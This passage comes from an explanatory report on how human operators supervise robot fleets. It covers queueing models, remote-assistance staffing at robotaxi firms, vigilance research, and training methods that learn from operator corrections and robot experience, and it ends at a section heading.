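Suppose one operator serves N robots in the order they call. Each robot works for NT minutes on average before calling for help, and its chance of calling in the next minute doesn't depend on how long it has been working. Help takes IT minutes on average, with many short calls and a few long ones. A waiting robot cannot call again, so new calls become rarer as the queue grows. This is a finite-source queue with exponential working and help times.

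Let pₙ be the share of time in which n robots are stopped, either waiting or receiving help. The other N − n robots are working, so calls arrive at a rate of (N − n)/NT. The operator finishes calls at a rate of 1/IT. Over a long shift, the number of stopped robots must rise from n to n + 1 as often as it falls back again, which gives

pₙ₊₁ = pₙ · (N − n) · IT/NT

Consider one operator supervising ten robots, each of which works for nine minutes on average and then needs an average of one minute of help. If pₙ is the share of time that n robots are waiting for or receiving help, then p₁ is 10/9 of p₀, p₂ equals p₁, p₃ is 8/9 of p₂, and so on. The shares have to add up to 1, so p₀ is about 0.17. This means all ten robots are working at once only 17% of the time, and the operator is busy for the other 83%.

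At that rate the operator finishes 0.83 calls a minute. After each call, a robot works for another nine minutes on average, so about 7.5 robots are working at any moment and 2.5 are stopped. Dividing 2.5 by 0.83 gives an average stop of about three minutes, with two minutes spent waiting and one being helped.

| Robots | Operator busy | Average wait for help | Robots working | Robots stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
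| 5 | 48% | 31 seconds | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 71% | 1 minute 15 seconds | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 83% | 2 minutes | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 15 | 98% | 5 minutes 18 seconds | 8.8 | 6.2 |

Going from five robots to ten yields 75% more work, but going from ten to fifteen yields only 18% more. The average number of robots working at once can never exceed nine, because the operator finishes at most one call a minute. The operator's free time also comes in short breaks, which average 54 seconds with ten robots.

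The model assumes that robots fail independently, but robots in one building may share a network, and a whole fleet may share a policy. Suppose a network fault stops all ten robots at once, and one person takes a minute to restart each. The last robot waits about nine minutes. By then some of the robots restarted earlier need help again, so it takes about 21 minutes on average until all ten are working together. With five robots, it takes a little over six minutes.

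A faulty software update would be worse, because the failures would return after each repair. If the update cut the neglect time from nine minutes to three, the fan-out would fall to four, and an operator with ten robots could keep only about three of them working at once.

### Two operators for twelve robots

*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Shanghai AI Laboratory in which two people supervise twelve robots. The robots practise laboratory chores to improve their policy, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, with as little human labour as possible.

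One person, the floor operator, watches the robots on site and presses a key on a portable keyboard when one seems about to fail. The robot stops, and a second person, the teleoperator, receives a notification and the robot's camera view in a headset, then corrects the problem by remote control. After an attempt, software keeps the robot locked while the floor operator puts the objects back, often in arrangements that are difficult for the policy.

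Zhai and colleagues divide the work this way because learning to teleoperate well can take weeks or even months. In the test-tube task, for example, the teleoperator has to slow down for the insertion and lift the tube high enough to clear the rack. Walking between benches would waste a skilled teleoperator's time. The division should also shorten each interaction, since the floor operator has already chosen which robot to teleoperate and when. But the two people can't easily stand in for each other, so all twelve robots depend on one teleoperator.

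Software can also call the teleoperator. A two-billion-parameter vision-language model checks each robot's situation at every step and predicts whether it needs a takeover. Zhai and colleagues trained the model using moments when the floor operator pressed the key as positive examples and moments from normal running as negative ones. The model therefore learns that operator's habits, including any tendency to press too early or too late. They report no accuracy for it, so it is unknown how much of the operator's monitoring it could replace.

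The policy was tested on four tasks: putting a beaker in a refrigerator, loading a plate of samples into a reader, moving four test tubes between racks, and placing a stir bar in a beaker and the beaker on a stirrer. Each task had a time limit of 60 to 200 seconds, and dropping a test tube or spilling liquid from the beaker counted as failure. The stirrer task had one round of further training and the others had two each.

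| Task | Success at the start | Last round, human corrections only | Last round, full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Sample plate | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Test tubes | 35% | 70% | 95% |
| Stirrer | 55% | 70% | 90% |

The full system added the robots' own recordings to the human corrections, after software had cut out idle stretches and mistakes. Both versions of the last round started from the same policy and used the same number of corrections, so the comparison is reasonable evidence that the extra recordings helped. The comparison doesn't test the division of labour, because both versions relied on the same two people. The team counted corrections (1,627 over the four tasks) rather than hours of labour. All the success rates are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 attempts per test. If so, the 80% success rate for the refrigerator is compatible with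 a true rate from about 56% to 94%.

Throughput in the refrigerator task rose from 10 successes an hour to 42, but a supervised robot would produce fewer. The final policy took 67 seconds per attempt, which allows about 54 attempts in an uninterrupted hour, or 43 successes at its 80% success rate. The other throughput figures can be calculated the same way, so they all seem to leave out time spent resetting the bench and waiting for a person. If twelve robots did this task without a pause, an attempt would end every five or six seconds, faster than anyone could put the beakers back. Some robots must have waited, but the results don't show how long.

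The arrangement's main advantage is a person who can see all the robots and reach any of them quickly. A home service would lose this because its robots would be in separate homes. The company would have to replace the floor operator with a failure detector, which also makes mistakes, and with householders who never agreed to do the job. HELP's robots also repeated a few tasks at prepared benches, without children, pets or passers-by. The system shows that two people can run twelve robots for training in a laboratory, but this is poor evidence that they could do so in homes or public places.

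### Seventy agents for 3,000 robotaxis

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, runs the largest comparable service. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent. The real ratio is uncertain because some of the cars are presumably parked or charging, and some of the 70 agents belong to a team that deals with collisions and the emergency services. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines.

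The agents answer requests from the cars' software rather than watching the cars continuously, much as an operator would answer a household robot's help requests. Seventy agents on duty at all times supply 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo's cars provide over 400,000 rides a week, so a ride takes at most about 1 minute 46 seconds of an agent's time on average. The real figure must be lower, since agents also spend time waiting for requests.

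All seven self-driving vehicle companies that Edward Markey, a Democratic senator, asked how often their remote staff intervene refused to disclose it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied only that the frequency varies (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Without that number, nobody outside the companies can calculate a neglect time or judge whether 43 cars per agent is a lot.

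The ratio would mean little for household robots in any case, because advising a car takes much less work than repairing a grasp. A car may only need a person to confirm that a traffic light is out, and its own software then does the driving. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some American staff could, in rare cases, prompt a stopped Waymo car to move forward at 2 mph to clear a lane, but that by February they had done this only in training. Tesla gives its staff more control and lets them drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. An operator who frees a plate from a dishwasher rack has to go through the whole takeover sequence and control the robot's movements. If advice takes 15 seconds, a repair takes 90, and each machine runs for nine minutes between calls, one person could serve 37 cars but only seven robots.

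The companies also say that a car will reject advice that is unsafe. This check has failed at least once. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. (Who should answer for such a mistake is a question for the discussion of how much autonomy to allow.)

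On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human agent. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. The spike in requests created a backlog, and the slow answers added to the congestion, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management rather than a software fault in the cars.

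Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and the internet, points out that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. An operator who helped cars in the order they called could waste time on one that was still blocked. The same problem could arise with robots in a warehouse aisle, though not with robots in separate homes.

### Attention, trust and false alarms

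The queue calculation assumes that the operator works equally well all day. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this is unlikely. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, who then gets less practice but has to handle the hardest cases. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely step in, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

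Her argument implies that fan-out rises less than longer neglect times suggest. Suppose four calls in five are easy and take 30 seconds, while the fifth takes three minutes, for an average of one minute. If a better policy handles all the easy cases, neglect time rises from nine minutes to 45. Every remaining call takes three minutes, so the fan-out is 16 robots per operator, rather than the 46 it would be if calls still averaged one minute.

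Bainbridge also doubted that people can watch for rare events for long. Norman Mackworth had tested this in an experiment published in 1948, after wartime radar operators were found to miss faint signals. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small jumps, and had to report the occasional double jump. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. An operator watching a robot as it vacuums an empty flat has a similar job, although there is more to look at.

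A person who notices a problem may still not understand it. Psychologists call knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next "situation awareness". In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris asked people to make navigation decisions with software that did varying amounts of the work. When the software failed, people who had relied on full automation took longer to decide for themselves. They had seen the relevant facts but understood them less well than people who had been making the decisions. An operator who is suddenly shown a robot's camera view in a headset faces the same difficulty.

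Reliable automation can also make people less watchful. In a 1993 study by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers steered and managed fuel in a simple flight simulation while monitoring an automatic engine system. They caught 82% of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when its reliability stayed constant. In a second experiment, people who only monitored the system caught most failures in both conditions. Overtrust may therefore be more dangerous when an operator supervises ten robots than when they supervise one, because attending to each robot distracts them from the others.

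False alarms have the opposite effect. In 1995 James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton gave people a main task and interrupted it with alarms, a known share of which were genuine. About 90% of the participants matched their response rate to that share. The hypothetical detector described earlier caught 40 of 50 failures, but only 30% of its alarms were genuine. An operator who answered a random 30% of its alarms would respond to about 12 of the 50 failures. A robot operator should do better, because a glance at the camera picture will often show whether an alarm is genuine, but each glance takes time from the other robots.

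### Novices and experts in a simulated tunnel

None of these classic experiments involved a modern robot. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. At CSIRO, the Australian research agency, 27 people watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had some background in robotics or AI, and five were experienced. The runs were recorded in advance, so everyone saw the same thing until they intervened. Each person could intervene once per tunnel by marking a point for the robot to drive to. The researchers then simulated what the robot would have done next.

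Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups. They reacted to obvious signs, such as a robot standing still near a wall, while experienced operators gave it time to free itself. One participant with intermediate experience waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solved a problem in that time. In fan-out terms, the novices shortened the robot's neglect time, but their interventions did not significantly increase the area explored compared with leaving the robot alone. Interventions by the more experienced groups did.

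In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. Its only serious mistake there came late in the run, when it chose a long passage it had already explored over a short new one, and few participants noticed.

Confidence was a poor guide to skill. On average, novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, the middle group at 4.2, and experienced operators at 6.8, though only 19 people answered this question. A service that lets operators decide how many robots they can handle might therefore overload its newest staff.

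Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help, but the study didn't test whether requests would have improved their performance. It included only five experts, and nobody had to divide their attention between robots. The statistical analysis appears to treat the 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four, so the differences are less certain than the published p-values suggest.

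### What improves supervision

Mackworth found two ways to keep watchers' performance from declining. Volunteers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their initial performance, and those who heard after each signal whether they had caught it largely did too. A robot service could provide similar feedback by showing operators the failures they missed, but regular rest is expensive because it doubles the number of people needed for continuous watching.

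Handing work back to the operator for short periods can also help them notice failures. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy repeated the engine-monitoring task and gave some volunteers manual control for ten minutes in the middle. After the automation resumed, these volunteers detected significantly more of its failures than people who had only monitored it. An operator who drove each robot for a few minutes per shift would also stay in practice and produce training data for the company.

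Hospitals have had some success in reducing alarms. Kelly Graham and Maria Cvach reported in 2010 that one unit at Johns Hopkins Hospital reduced its critical monitor alarms by 43% after staff revised the alarm settings and received training. That figure does not measure how many real emergencies the nurses caught. The robot software described earlier, which learns when human help is worthwhile, also reduced unnecessary alerts.

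Companies can also shorten waits by putting operators in a shared pool. In the queue model, a call to one operator with ten robots waits about two minutes on average. If two operators share twenty robots and whoever is free takes the next call, the average wait drops to about 83 seconds. This assumes that either operator can understand any robot's situation equally fast. Patel and Pinciroli (2019) warn that when several people control a group of robots, they may lose engagement, awareness of the task, and trust in the system and each other. A pool therefore needs a clear record of who is handling which robot.

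None of this helps much if operators are exhausted. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour day or night shifts three or four days a week, an average of 42 hours a week. Interiano says they leave their workstations for breaks, receive training on fatigue and can take time off when they are too tired. The company also limits phones and unrelated conversation in the workspace. This removes distractions when calls come in from trucks, but may make it harder to stay alert on a quiet night. The letter doesn't include the number of calls a person handles in a shift.

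Companies that run household robots have published even less about their operators' hours and workload. They could check their own call logs for signs of overwork. If robots wait longer for help in the last hours of a shift than in the first, with no increase in calls, the operators are probably tired or are supervising too many robots.

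## How corrections and robot experience improve the policy

An operator who frees a stuck plate from a dishwasher rack fixes the problem only in that kitchen. If the developer also trains the policy on a recording of the correction, other robots may stop getting plates stuck in the same way. Roboticists call this post-training, which means training a broadly trained policy further on particular tasks, often with data from its own attempts. They need post-training because copying good demonstrations has a basic flaw.

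### How small errors grow

A person who demonstrates a task well rarely makes mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from them. The policy's movements differ slightly from the demonstrator's, and after a few cycles the gripper may be a centimetre away from any position in the recordings. The policy has no example to follow there, so its next movement is more likely to be wrong and to take the gripper even further from the recorded positions.

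In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell of Carnegie Mellon University calculated how bad this can get. Suppose a task has T steps, each either good or bad, and the policy chooses wrongly with probability ε in the situations that a demonstrator meets. Compared with the demonstrator, the policy then adds at most this many bad steps on average:

T²ε

There are T chances to make a first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps.

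A year later, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell showed that the growth can be linear if the policy does well in the situations it gets into itself. Let ε now be its error rate in those situations. Let u be the most bad steps that one mistake can add if the demonstrator does everything afterwards. The limit becomes

uTε

Suppose a robot runs two control cycles a second and averages one error per 1,000 cycles in familiar situations. If it never recovers from an error, it spends an average of 4.9 cycles off course in a 50-second task and 18.8 in a 100-second task, so doubling the task's length nearly quadruples the time off course. (The T² formula gives upper limits of 10 and 40 cycles because it covers the worst case.) If the robot always recovers within five cycles, the averages are at most 0.5 and 1.0.

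The linear limit is useful only when mistakes are easy to repair. If one dropped glass spoils the rest of the task, u is close to T and the limit is no better than before.

### DAgger and human-gated takeovers

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell also proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which trains a policy on the situations its own mistakes lead to. A developer first trains a policy on demonstrations and runs it. An expert then labels each situation the policy reached with the right action. The developer adds these labeled situations to the earlier data, retrains on everything, and repeats the process. With enough rounds, DAgger comes within a constant of the linear limit if some policy of the chosen type can fit all the labels well.

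Three researchers tested DAgger on a kart-racing game. Adding ordinary demonstrations did not improve the driving, because the expert's laps were all much alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track.

Steering a kart takes one number at a time, while controlling a two-armed robot may take 14. In DAgger, the policy also stays in control while the expert supplies corrections, so the expert's hand movements don't change what the expert sees. Few people can demonstrate a careful grasp without seeing the effect of their movements, and the policy can break something in the meantime.

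Michael Kelly and colleagues removed this difficulty in 2019 with HG-DAgger (HG stands for "human-gated"). A person watches the policy and decides when to take control. The system records the person's actions only during the takeover, adds them to the training data, and then hands control back. This is close to what robot operators do today, and it produces corrections in the kinds of situations that demonstrations leave out. But the training data now depends on what the person notices, so if an operator overlooks a dripping tap, the policy gets no example of closing it.

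### Which frames of a takeover to use

Some of what an operator does during a takeover is not worth copying. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), from Tsinghua University, AgiBot and Infinigence AI, select the useful part by keeping only runs that ended in success and labeling each frame by whether the policy or the operator was in control.

Their policy produces 30 movement targets at a time, enough for one second, so each training example must also cover one second. The software accepts an example only if the operator supplied every target in it. Without this rule, an example could begin with the mistake that made the takeover necessary and end with the operator's correction.

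The software also drops the first few possible training examples from every takeover, because the operator may be hesitating or may move the arm abruptly while getting used to the controls. A policy trained on those examples could learn to freeze or lurch when it needs to recover.

At 30 frames per second, a four-second takeover contains 120 frames and 91 possible overlapping one-second examples. If the developer drops the first 15 examples, 76 remain. A takeover shorter than a second normally yields no examples, even if it kept a glass from falling.

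Another, more debatable filter ignores the examples with the largest errors in each training batch. Yu and colleagues use it because they found that between 5% and 10% of the examples in their batches produced unusually large errors. They acknowledge that a large error does not prove that the operator was wrong. Some of the ignored examples may be unusual corrections that the policy badly needed.

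### Learning from results with Recap

Training a policy only to copy corrections leaves most of a robot's experience unused. A robot that works all day records many hours of its own attempts, but a policy that copied all of them would also copy the robot's mistakes. Reinforcement learning can learn from both the successes and the mistakes, because it trains the policy on how well the robot's actions turned out.

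In November 2025, Physical Intelligence applied this idea to a large general-purpose policy, π∗0.6, using a method called Recap. Recap combines demonstrations, operator corrections and the robot's own successful and failed attempts (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π∗0.6*).

Training begins with a second network, the value function, which uses the camera images and the instruction to estimate how far the robot is from finishing. Each step counts as −1, a successful end as 0, and a failure as a large penalty. A value of −100 therefore means about 100 steps remain, while a scene that usually leads to failure has a much lower value.

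The software then compares what happened with what the value function predicted. If r is the count for each step and V the estimated value, the advantage of the movements made over N steps is

A = rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ)

with n standing for N in the subscripts. Suppose a robot making an espresso has an estimated 100 steps left. It works for 30 steps, after which the estimate is 60. The advantage is −30 − 60 + 100 = 10, so the robot is ten steps ahead of expectations. If the metal filter holder slipped and the new estimate is 90, the advantage is −20.

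Next, the software adds the label "Advantage: positive" to the policy's input if the advantage is above a threshold for that task, and "Advantage: negative" if not. The policy trains on all the recordings and so learns which movements go with each label. When the robot is working, the software gives the policy the positive label so that it produces the movements that go with that label.

For example, suppose that in 100 past attempts the robot grasped a cup 80 times by the rim and 20 times by the handle. If 10% of the rim grasps and 60% of the handle grasps received a positive label, the data contains 8 positive rim grasps and 12 positive handle grasps. A policy that reproduces only the positive grasps will choose the handle 60% of the time instead of 20%.

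This works only if the robot or an operator has tried the better grasp at least occasionally. Corrections help because an operator can show the robot a movement it would be unlikely to find by itself. Amin and colleagues use corrections mainly to demonstrate such movements and to fix large mistakes. They expect corrections to help less with finer qualities such as speed, which the robot can improve by practising.

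The developers can repeat the cycle, though they often saw a large improvement after one round. They retrain from the original broadly trained networks each time, because continuing from the last round's networks could let the policy drift.

Amin and colleagues tested Recap on laundry, coffee and cardboard boxes. The robot had to make a double espresso within 200 seconds without a serious mistake such as a spill, and fold and stack a button-up shirt within 500 seconds. On these two tasks, successes per hour more than doubled and the failure rate fell by at least half. The robot also made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

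The long runs are impressive, but they don't show how many of the drinks or folds were good. The main results come from training on both corrections and the robot's own attempts, so they don't show what either would have achieved alone. People supplied demonstrations, took control when the robot went wrong, and judged whether each run had succeeded.

### Sixteen robots that learn while they work

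Recap collects a batch of experience, retrains the policy and then sends the robots back to work. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) retrain the policy continuously. The researchers, most of them at AgiBot, used 16 two-armed robots that shared one policy. Four restocked and tidied grocery shelves, coolers and freezers. The other 12 worked in groups of three, brewing tea, making fruit juice, mixing cocktails and packing shoes. In a separate eight-hour test of the system, a finished run typically took 41 seconds to reach the training computers, and a new policy typically took 38 seconds to reach a robot.

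Wang and colleagues' method also differs from Recap in how it uses estimated values. Recap makes the policy favour the better movements already in its data. Wang and colleagues train a network to score each movement sequence, calculate which small changes would raise the score, and train the policy to make them. Another network estimates the whole range of scores that past movements earned in a given situation, because an average would hide a movement that rarely worked but could be repeated. On the long tasks, using this network instead of one that estimated a single number raised the average score from 0.78 to 0.91.

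The table compares the result with other kinds of training, all of which Wang and colleagues ran themselves. In the long tasks, which took three to five minutes, each step earned 1 point for a clean success, 0.5 for a small flaw or one retry, and 0 for a failure.

| Training | Grocery tasks, success rate | Long tasks, score per step | Average over eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 84% | 0.68 | 0.76 |
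| HG-DAgger | 96% | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Recap, adapted to eight tasks | 95% | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| New method, before the robots went to work | 97% | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| New method, after four hours of work | 99% | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Wang and colleagues call the final figure of 95% an average success rate, but half of it consists of partial credit. The tea task scored 0.89. If it has eight steps worth one point each, the robot lost an average of nearly one point per run, which could mean one failed step or two flawed ones in almost every run. The score doesn't show how often the robot made a drinkable cup of tea.

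The four hours of learning on the job produced about 60 robot-hours of experience. Before that, people had recorded 336.6 hours of demonstrations and spent 187.9 hours steering the robots into likely failures to give the system examples of them. These 524.5 hours make up 80% of the data collected before the robots went to work, and are almost nine times the experience gained on the job. Operators also took control when runs needed correction, and every run had to be labeled a success or failure.

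### Ninety-six robots without new corrections

Because a larger fleet needs more operators, Yu and colleagues tried to improve a policy without further corrections. Their process, Collective Experience Learning, still starts with demonstrations and takeovers. After that, the robots supply all the movements, and the policy imitates only successful runs.

The policy trains more often on parts of successful runs that resemble the lead-up to a failure. When a run fails, the software takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from shortly before the end and finds the ten most similar stretches in successful runs. It trains the policy more often on these stretches, along with the second before and after each. If one robot fails to get the second flower into a vase, for example, the policy trains more on other robots' successful attempts at that step.

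In a phone-packaging test with 16 robots, the policy's success rate rose from 79.2% to 86.7% with the search but fell to 64.2% without it. Imitating its own successes at random had therefore made the policy worse.

The next table gives the success rate at each stage for the largest fleet used on each task. The last column gives the rate when six people drove the robots through the same tasks.

| Task | Demonstrations | After corrections | After fleet experience | People driving |
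|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% (16 robots) | 90.8% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% (16 robots) | 82.5% |
| Charging a phone | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% (16 robots) | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% (32 robots) | 83.3% |
| Packaging a phone | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% (96 robots) | 75.0% |

After corrections, the policy averaged 81.0%, close to the 80.7% that people achieved when operating the robot. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the two differ by up to 12 percentage points on single tasks. After learning from experience, the policy reached 97.3%, well above the people who had taught it. Imitation alone would be unlikely to produce that result, which is the best evidence so far that robots can improve without an operator showing them how.

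Each figure comes from 120 attempts on two robots that had supplied no training data. For phone packaging, 118 successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 94% to 99.5%. All the robots were the same model, though, and each policy had learned a single tabletop task. During training, some robots succeeded in most runs while others failed in most, so two test robots may not represent the fleet.

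With small fleets, training lowered the success rate at phone packaging, from 79.2% to 51% with four robots and to 71% with eight. With 16 robots, success rose above the starting point, and it kept rising as the fleet grew to 96 robots. Every robot worked for the same length of time, so the larger fleets also collected more data. A few robots might do as well if they ran for longer, but the experiment did not test this.

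Yu and colleagues also tried a simplified version of Recap on phone packaging, with a single round and a different value function. It got 75.0%, lower than where they started. Physical Intelligence ran neither this comparison nor the one with 16 robots, so the two comparisons are weak evidence about which method is best.

People still had plenty of work without corrections. In just under seven hours, the 96 robots completed 9,834 runs, or 24 a minute. After each run, someone had to record whether it had succeeded and take the phone, charger, cable and manual out of the box again. Even at 30 seconds per run, this would have kept 12 people busy throughout. Operators also watched for danger.

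### How operators' habits enter the policy

A policy that learns from corrections can also learn the operator's faults. The six people who operated the robots had very different results. One packaged the phone in 5 of 20 attempts, while two others each did so in 19. The operator who did worst at packaging arranged the flowers perfectly every time, so a company can't identify its best teachers from a single test.

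Keeping only successful runs removes some poor corrections, but a person can succeed slowly or by an odd route. If an operator always pauses above the cup before grasping it, the policy will probably learn to pause too. Recap labels every human correction as positive instead of using its value function, which could in principle identify such a correction as poor. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always correct well, but they also say that even experts can't guarantee consistent corrections.

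Learning from only one operator may be particularly risky. When Yu and colleagues collected takeovers on one robot, success at assembling the stool dropped from 63.3% to 1.7%. With four robots it rose to 80%, but with 16 it fell back to 63.3%. They suggest that the policy trained on one robot's data had adapted too closely to one person's behaviour and that robot's surroundings, but the experiment can't separate these two causes.

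Wang and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem. HG-DAgger raised the score for packing shoes from 0.70 to 0.90 but lowered the score for tea from 0.64 to 0.60. They think inconsistent corrections are the likely reason.

When operators step in matters too. Novices stepped in soonest in the simulated tunnels described earlier. If a novice takes over at the first missed grasp, the recording shows the novice's solution but not any recovery the robot might have made by itself.

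Recordings also leave out the operator's reasons. Suppose an operator steers the robot away from a cupboard because the customer marked it off-limits before the visit. The policy receives only the camera view and the instruction, neither of which includes the rule. It may learn to avoid cupboards of that colour, or learn nothing useful.

Training on the robot's own experience doesn't remove human error, because people still judge which runs succeeded. If someone glances at the microwave, sees a bowl inside and marks the run as successful, the policy will learn to repeat that run even if the bowl was metal.

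### Does supervision phase itself out?

Tau's chief executive, Koch, expects to do without operators for vacuuming and stairs around 2028 or 2029. The evidence partly supports this, since takeovers fall on tasks for which developers collect enough data. Weave's robots needed half as many interventions per load after Weave's recordings went into early training, and the recordings that Yu and colleagues used for their comparison with Recap show a larger drop. In phone packaging, operators controlled 58% of the recorded frames during the correction stage and 4.5% in later recordings made with the corrected policy. For the stool, their share fell from 56% to 21%.

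Some of that drop may reflect how the team collected the data. The earlier recordings include only successful runs, while the later ones also include failures, in which operators may not have intervened. But unaided success rates also improved, which suggests that much of the drop is real.

Progress slows as failures become rarer. At a success rate of 79.2%, a developer sees 100 failures in about 480 runs. At 98.3%, it takes about 6,000 runs, which would keep one phone-packaging robot busy for about 400 hours and the fleet of 96 for just over four. A fault that appears once in 10,000 runs would turn up only about once a day even in that fleet, and far less often at a small cleaning company with eight robots. A single example may not be enough to learn from.

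Training can't repair hardware either. During the 96-robot run, 22 robots had a total of 30 faults, including nine in batteries, joints, sensors and other parts. On average, a fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes. The robots lost only 1.3% of their working time to faults, but people still had to deal with broken parts and reset the scene.

As a policy improves, the time people spend labelling results falls much more slowly than the time they spend taking over. Suppose a service completes 1,000 runs a day, operators take over in 20% of them for two minutes each, and someone spends five seconds judging each result. Takeovers occupy 400 minutes a day and judging occupies 83. If better training cuts takeovers to 2% of runs, they occupy only 40 minutes, but judging still takes 83. Software could do much of the judging, though it would also make mistakes. Homes don't need staff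 to reset them after a successful run, because the people who live there make new messes in daily life.

When a robot learns a new chore, operators have to start by doing most of the work, which is the most demanding form of supervision. For each of their long tasks, Wang and colleagues used between 37 and 102 hours of demonstrations, followed by takeovers once the robots were at work. Broader early training can reduce the task data needed, as Figure found when Helix 2.5 matched its predecessor with half as much. But a company that sells cleaning by the visit has good reason to keep adding chores, and operators would have to do this again for each one.

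The number of operators could therefore rise even as each robot needs less help. A company that halves the takeover time per robot but triples its fleet needs 50% more operator time, even without adding new chores.

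## Whether supervision produces human-like reasoning

The robot fleet that learned to package phones became more reliable than the people who taught it. The robots may have learned something about how boxes and phones fit together, or only which movements tend to go with which camera images. Nobody can tell which until something changes, for example if a box opens from the other side.

Human-like reasoning here means four abilities that people combine when they do an unfamiliar chore. Each can be tested separately.

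| Ability | What a person does in a strange kitchen | A test for a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Recombining known skills | Works a new appliance from experience with ovens and drawers | Set a task that is absent from the training data but whose parts are present |
| Planning and revising | Looks for a catch when a drawer won't open | Block a step and see whether the next attempt is different |
| Tracking causes | Knows that the dial heats the oven and the light beside it doesn't | Separate two things that always went together in training |
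| Knowing why an action is appropriate | Keeps a metal bowl out of the microwave but puts it in the oven | Change the reason for a rule and see whether the behaviour changes |

The definition doesn't cover consciousness. It also doesn't require perfect reasoning, since people do unreasonable things too, such as pressing a lift button five times. A robot may have one of these abilities and lack the others.

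Anyone judging a supervised robot's reasoning must also ask where it came from. If someone asks for warm soup and the robot uses the microwave, an operator may have told it to, the policy may have copied recordings in which people always used the microwave, or a model trained on text and images may have supplied the general knowledge that microwaves heat food. Testing the robot without the operator rules out the first explanation, and unplugging the microwave helps to separate the other two. A robot that only copies will probably put the soup in the microwave anyway, while one that can use general knowledge might look for a saucepan.

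### The air fryer

Physical Intelligence's π0.7, a VLA released in April 2026, is the best-documented case. Besides a task and camera images, its input can include the current step in words, labels for the desired speed and quality, and subgoal images, which are generated pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). The labels work much like Recap's, and the training data includes runs by Recap-trained policies.

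The current step is the important part for this question. In the notation used earlier, with s for the step,

(aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …) = π(oₜ, ℓ, sₜ)

where ℓ is the whole task, such as "load a sweet potato into the air fryer". The researchers tried this task, for which they had collected no demonstrations, with three different sources for s.

According to Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), the robot completed only part of the task, after a few false starts, when given just the overall instruction. A person then coached it aloud, one step at a time, with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". π0.7 did much better with this coaching, and generated subgoal images helped further. The older policies π0.5 and π0.6 did very poorly with the same kind of coaching because they couldn't follow the instructions well enough. The team then used records of the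 coaching to train a planner that outputs the next step, given the camera images, the task and the steps so far. Ai and colleagues found that the robot performed roughly as well with this planner as with coaching on five tasks, including toasting a bagel and scooping rice into a cooker, without any new recordings of movements.

In the coached runs, a person worked out the order of the steps, and the policy generated the arm movements needed to open an air fryer. The planner then reproduced an order that people had already found. This is useful because a coach can just talk instead of learning teleoperation. But the team compared coached and planned runs of the same tasks, so the results are weak evidence of planning. A harder test would be to start with the basket open or jammed and see whether the planner changed the steps.

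The coach's wording can also greatly affect the robot's success rate. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, Lucy Shi, a researcher at the company, describes an early air-fryer experiment with a 5% success rate. The team spent about half an hour improving how it explained the task, and the rate rose to 95%. The policy evidently had most of the necessary skills already, but a person had to find the right wording. Household users are unlikely to spend half an hour doing that.

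Across all the experiments, success rates on familiar tasks were often above 90%, compared with 60% to 80% on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot. An operator would therefore have to rescue or abandon two to four unfamiliar tasks in ten.

### How unfamiliar the air fryer was

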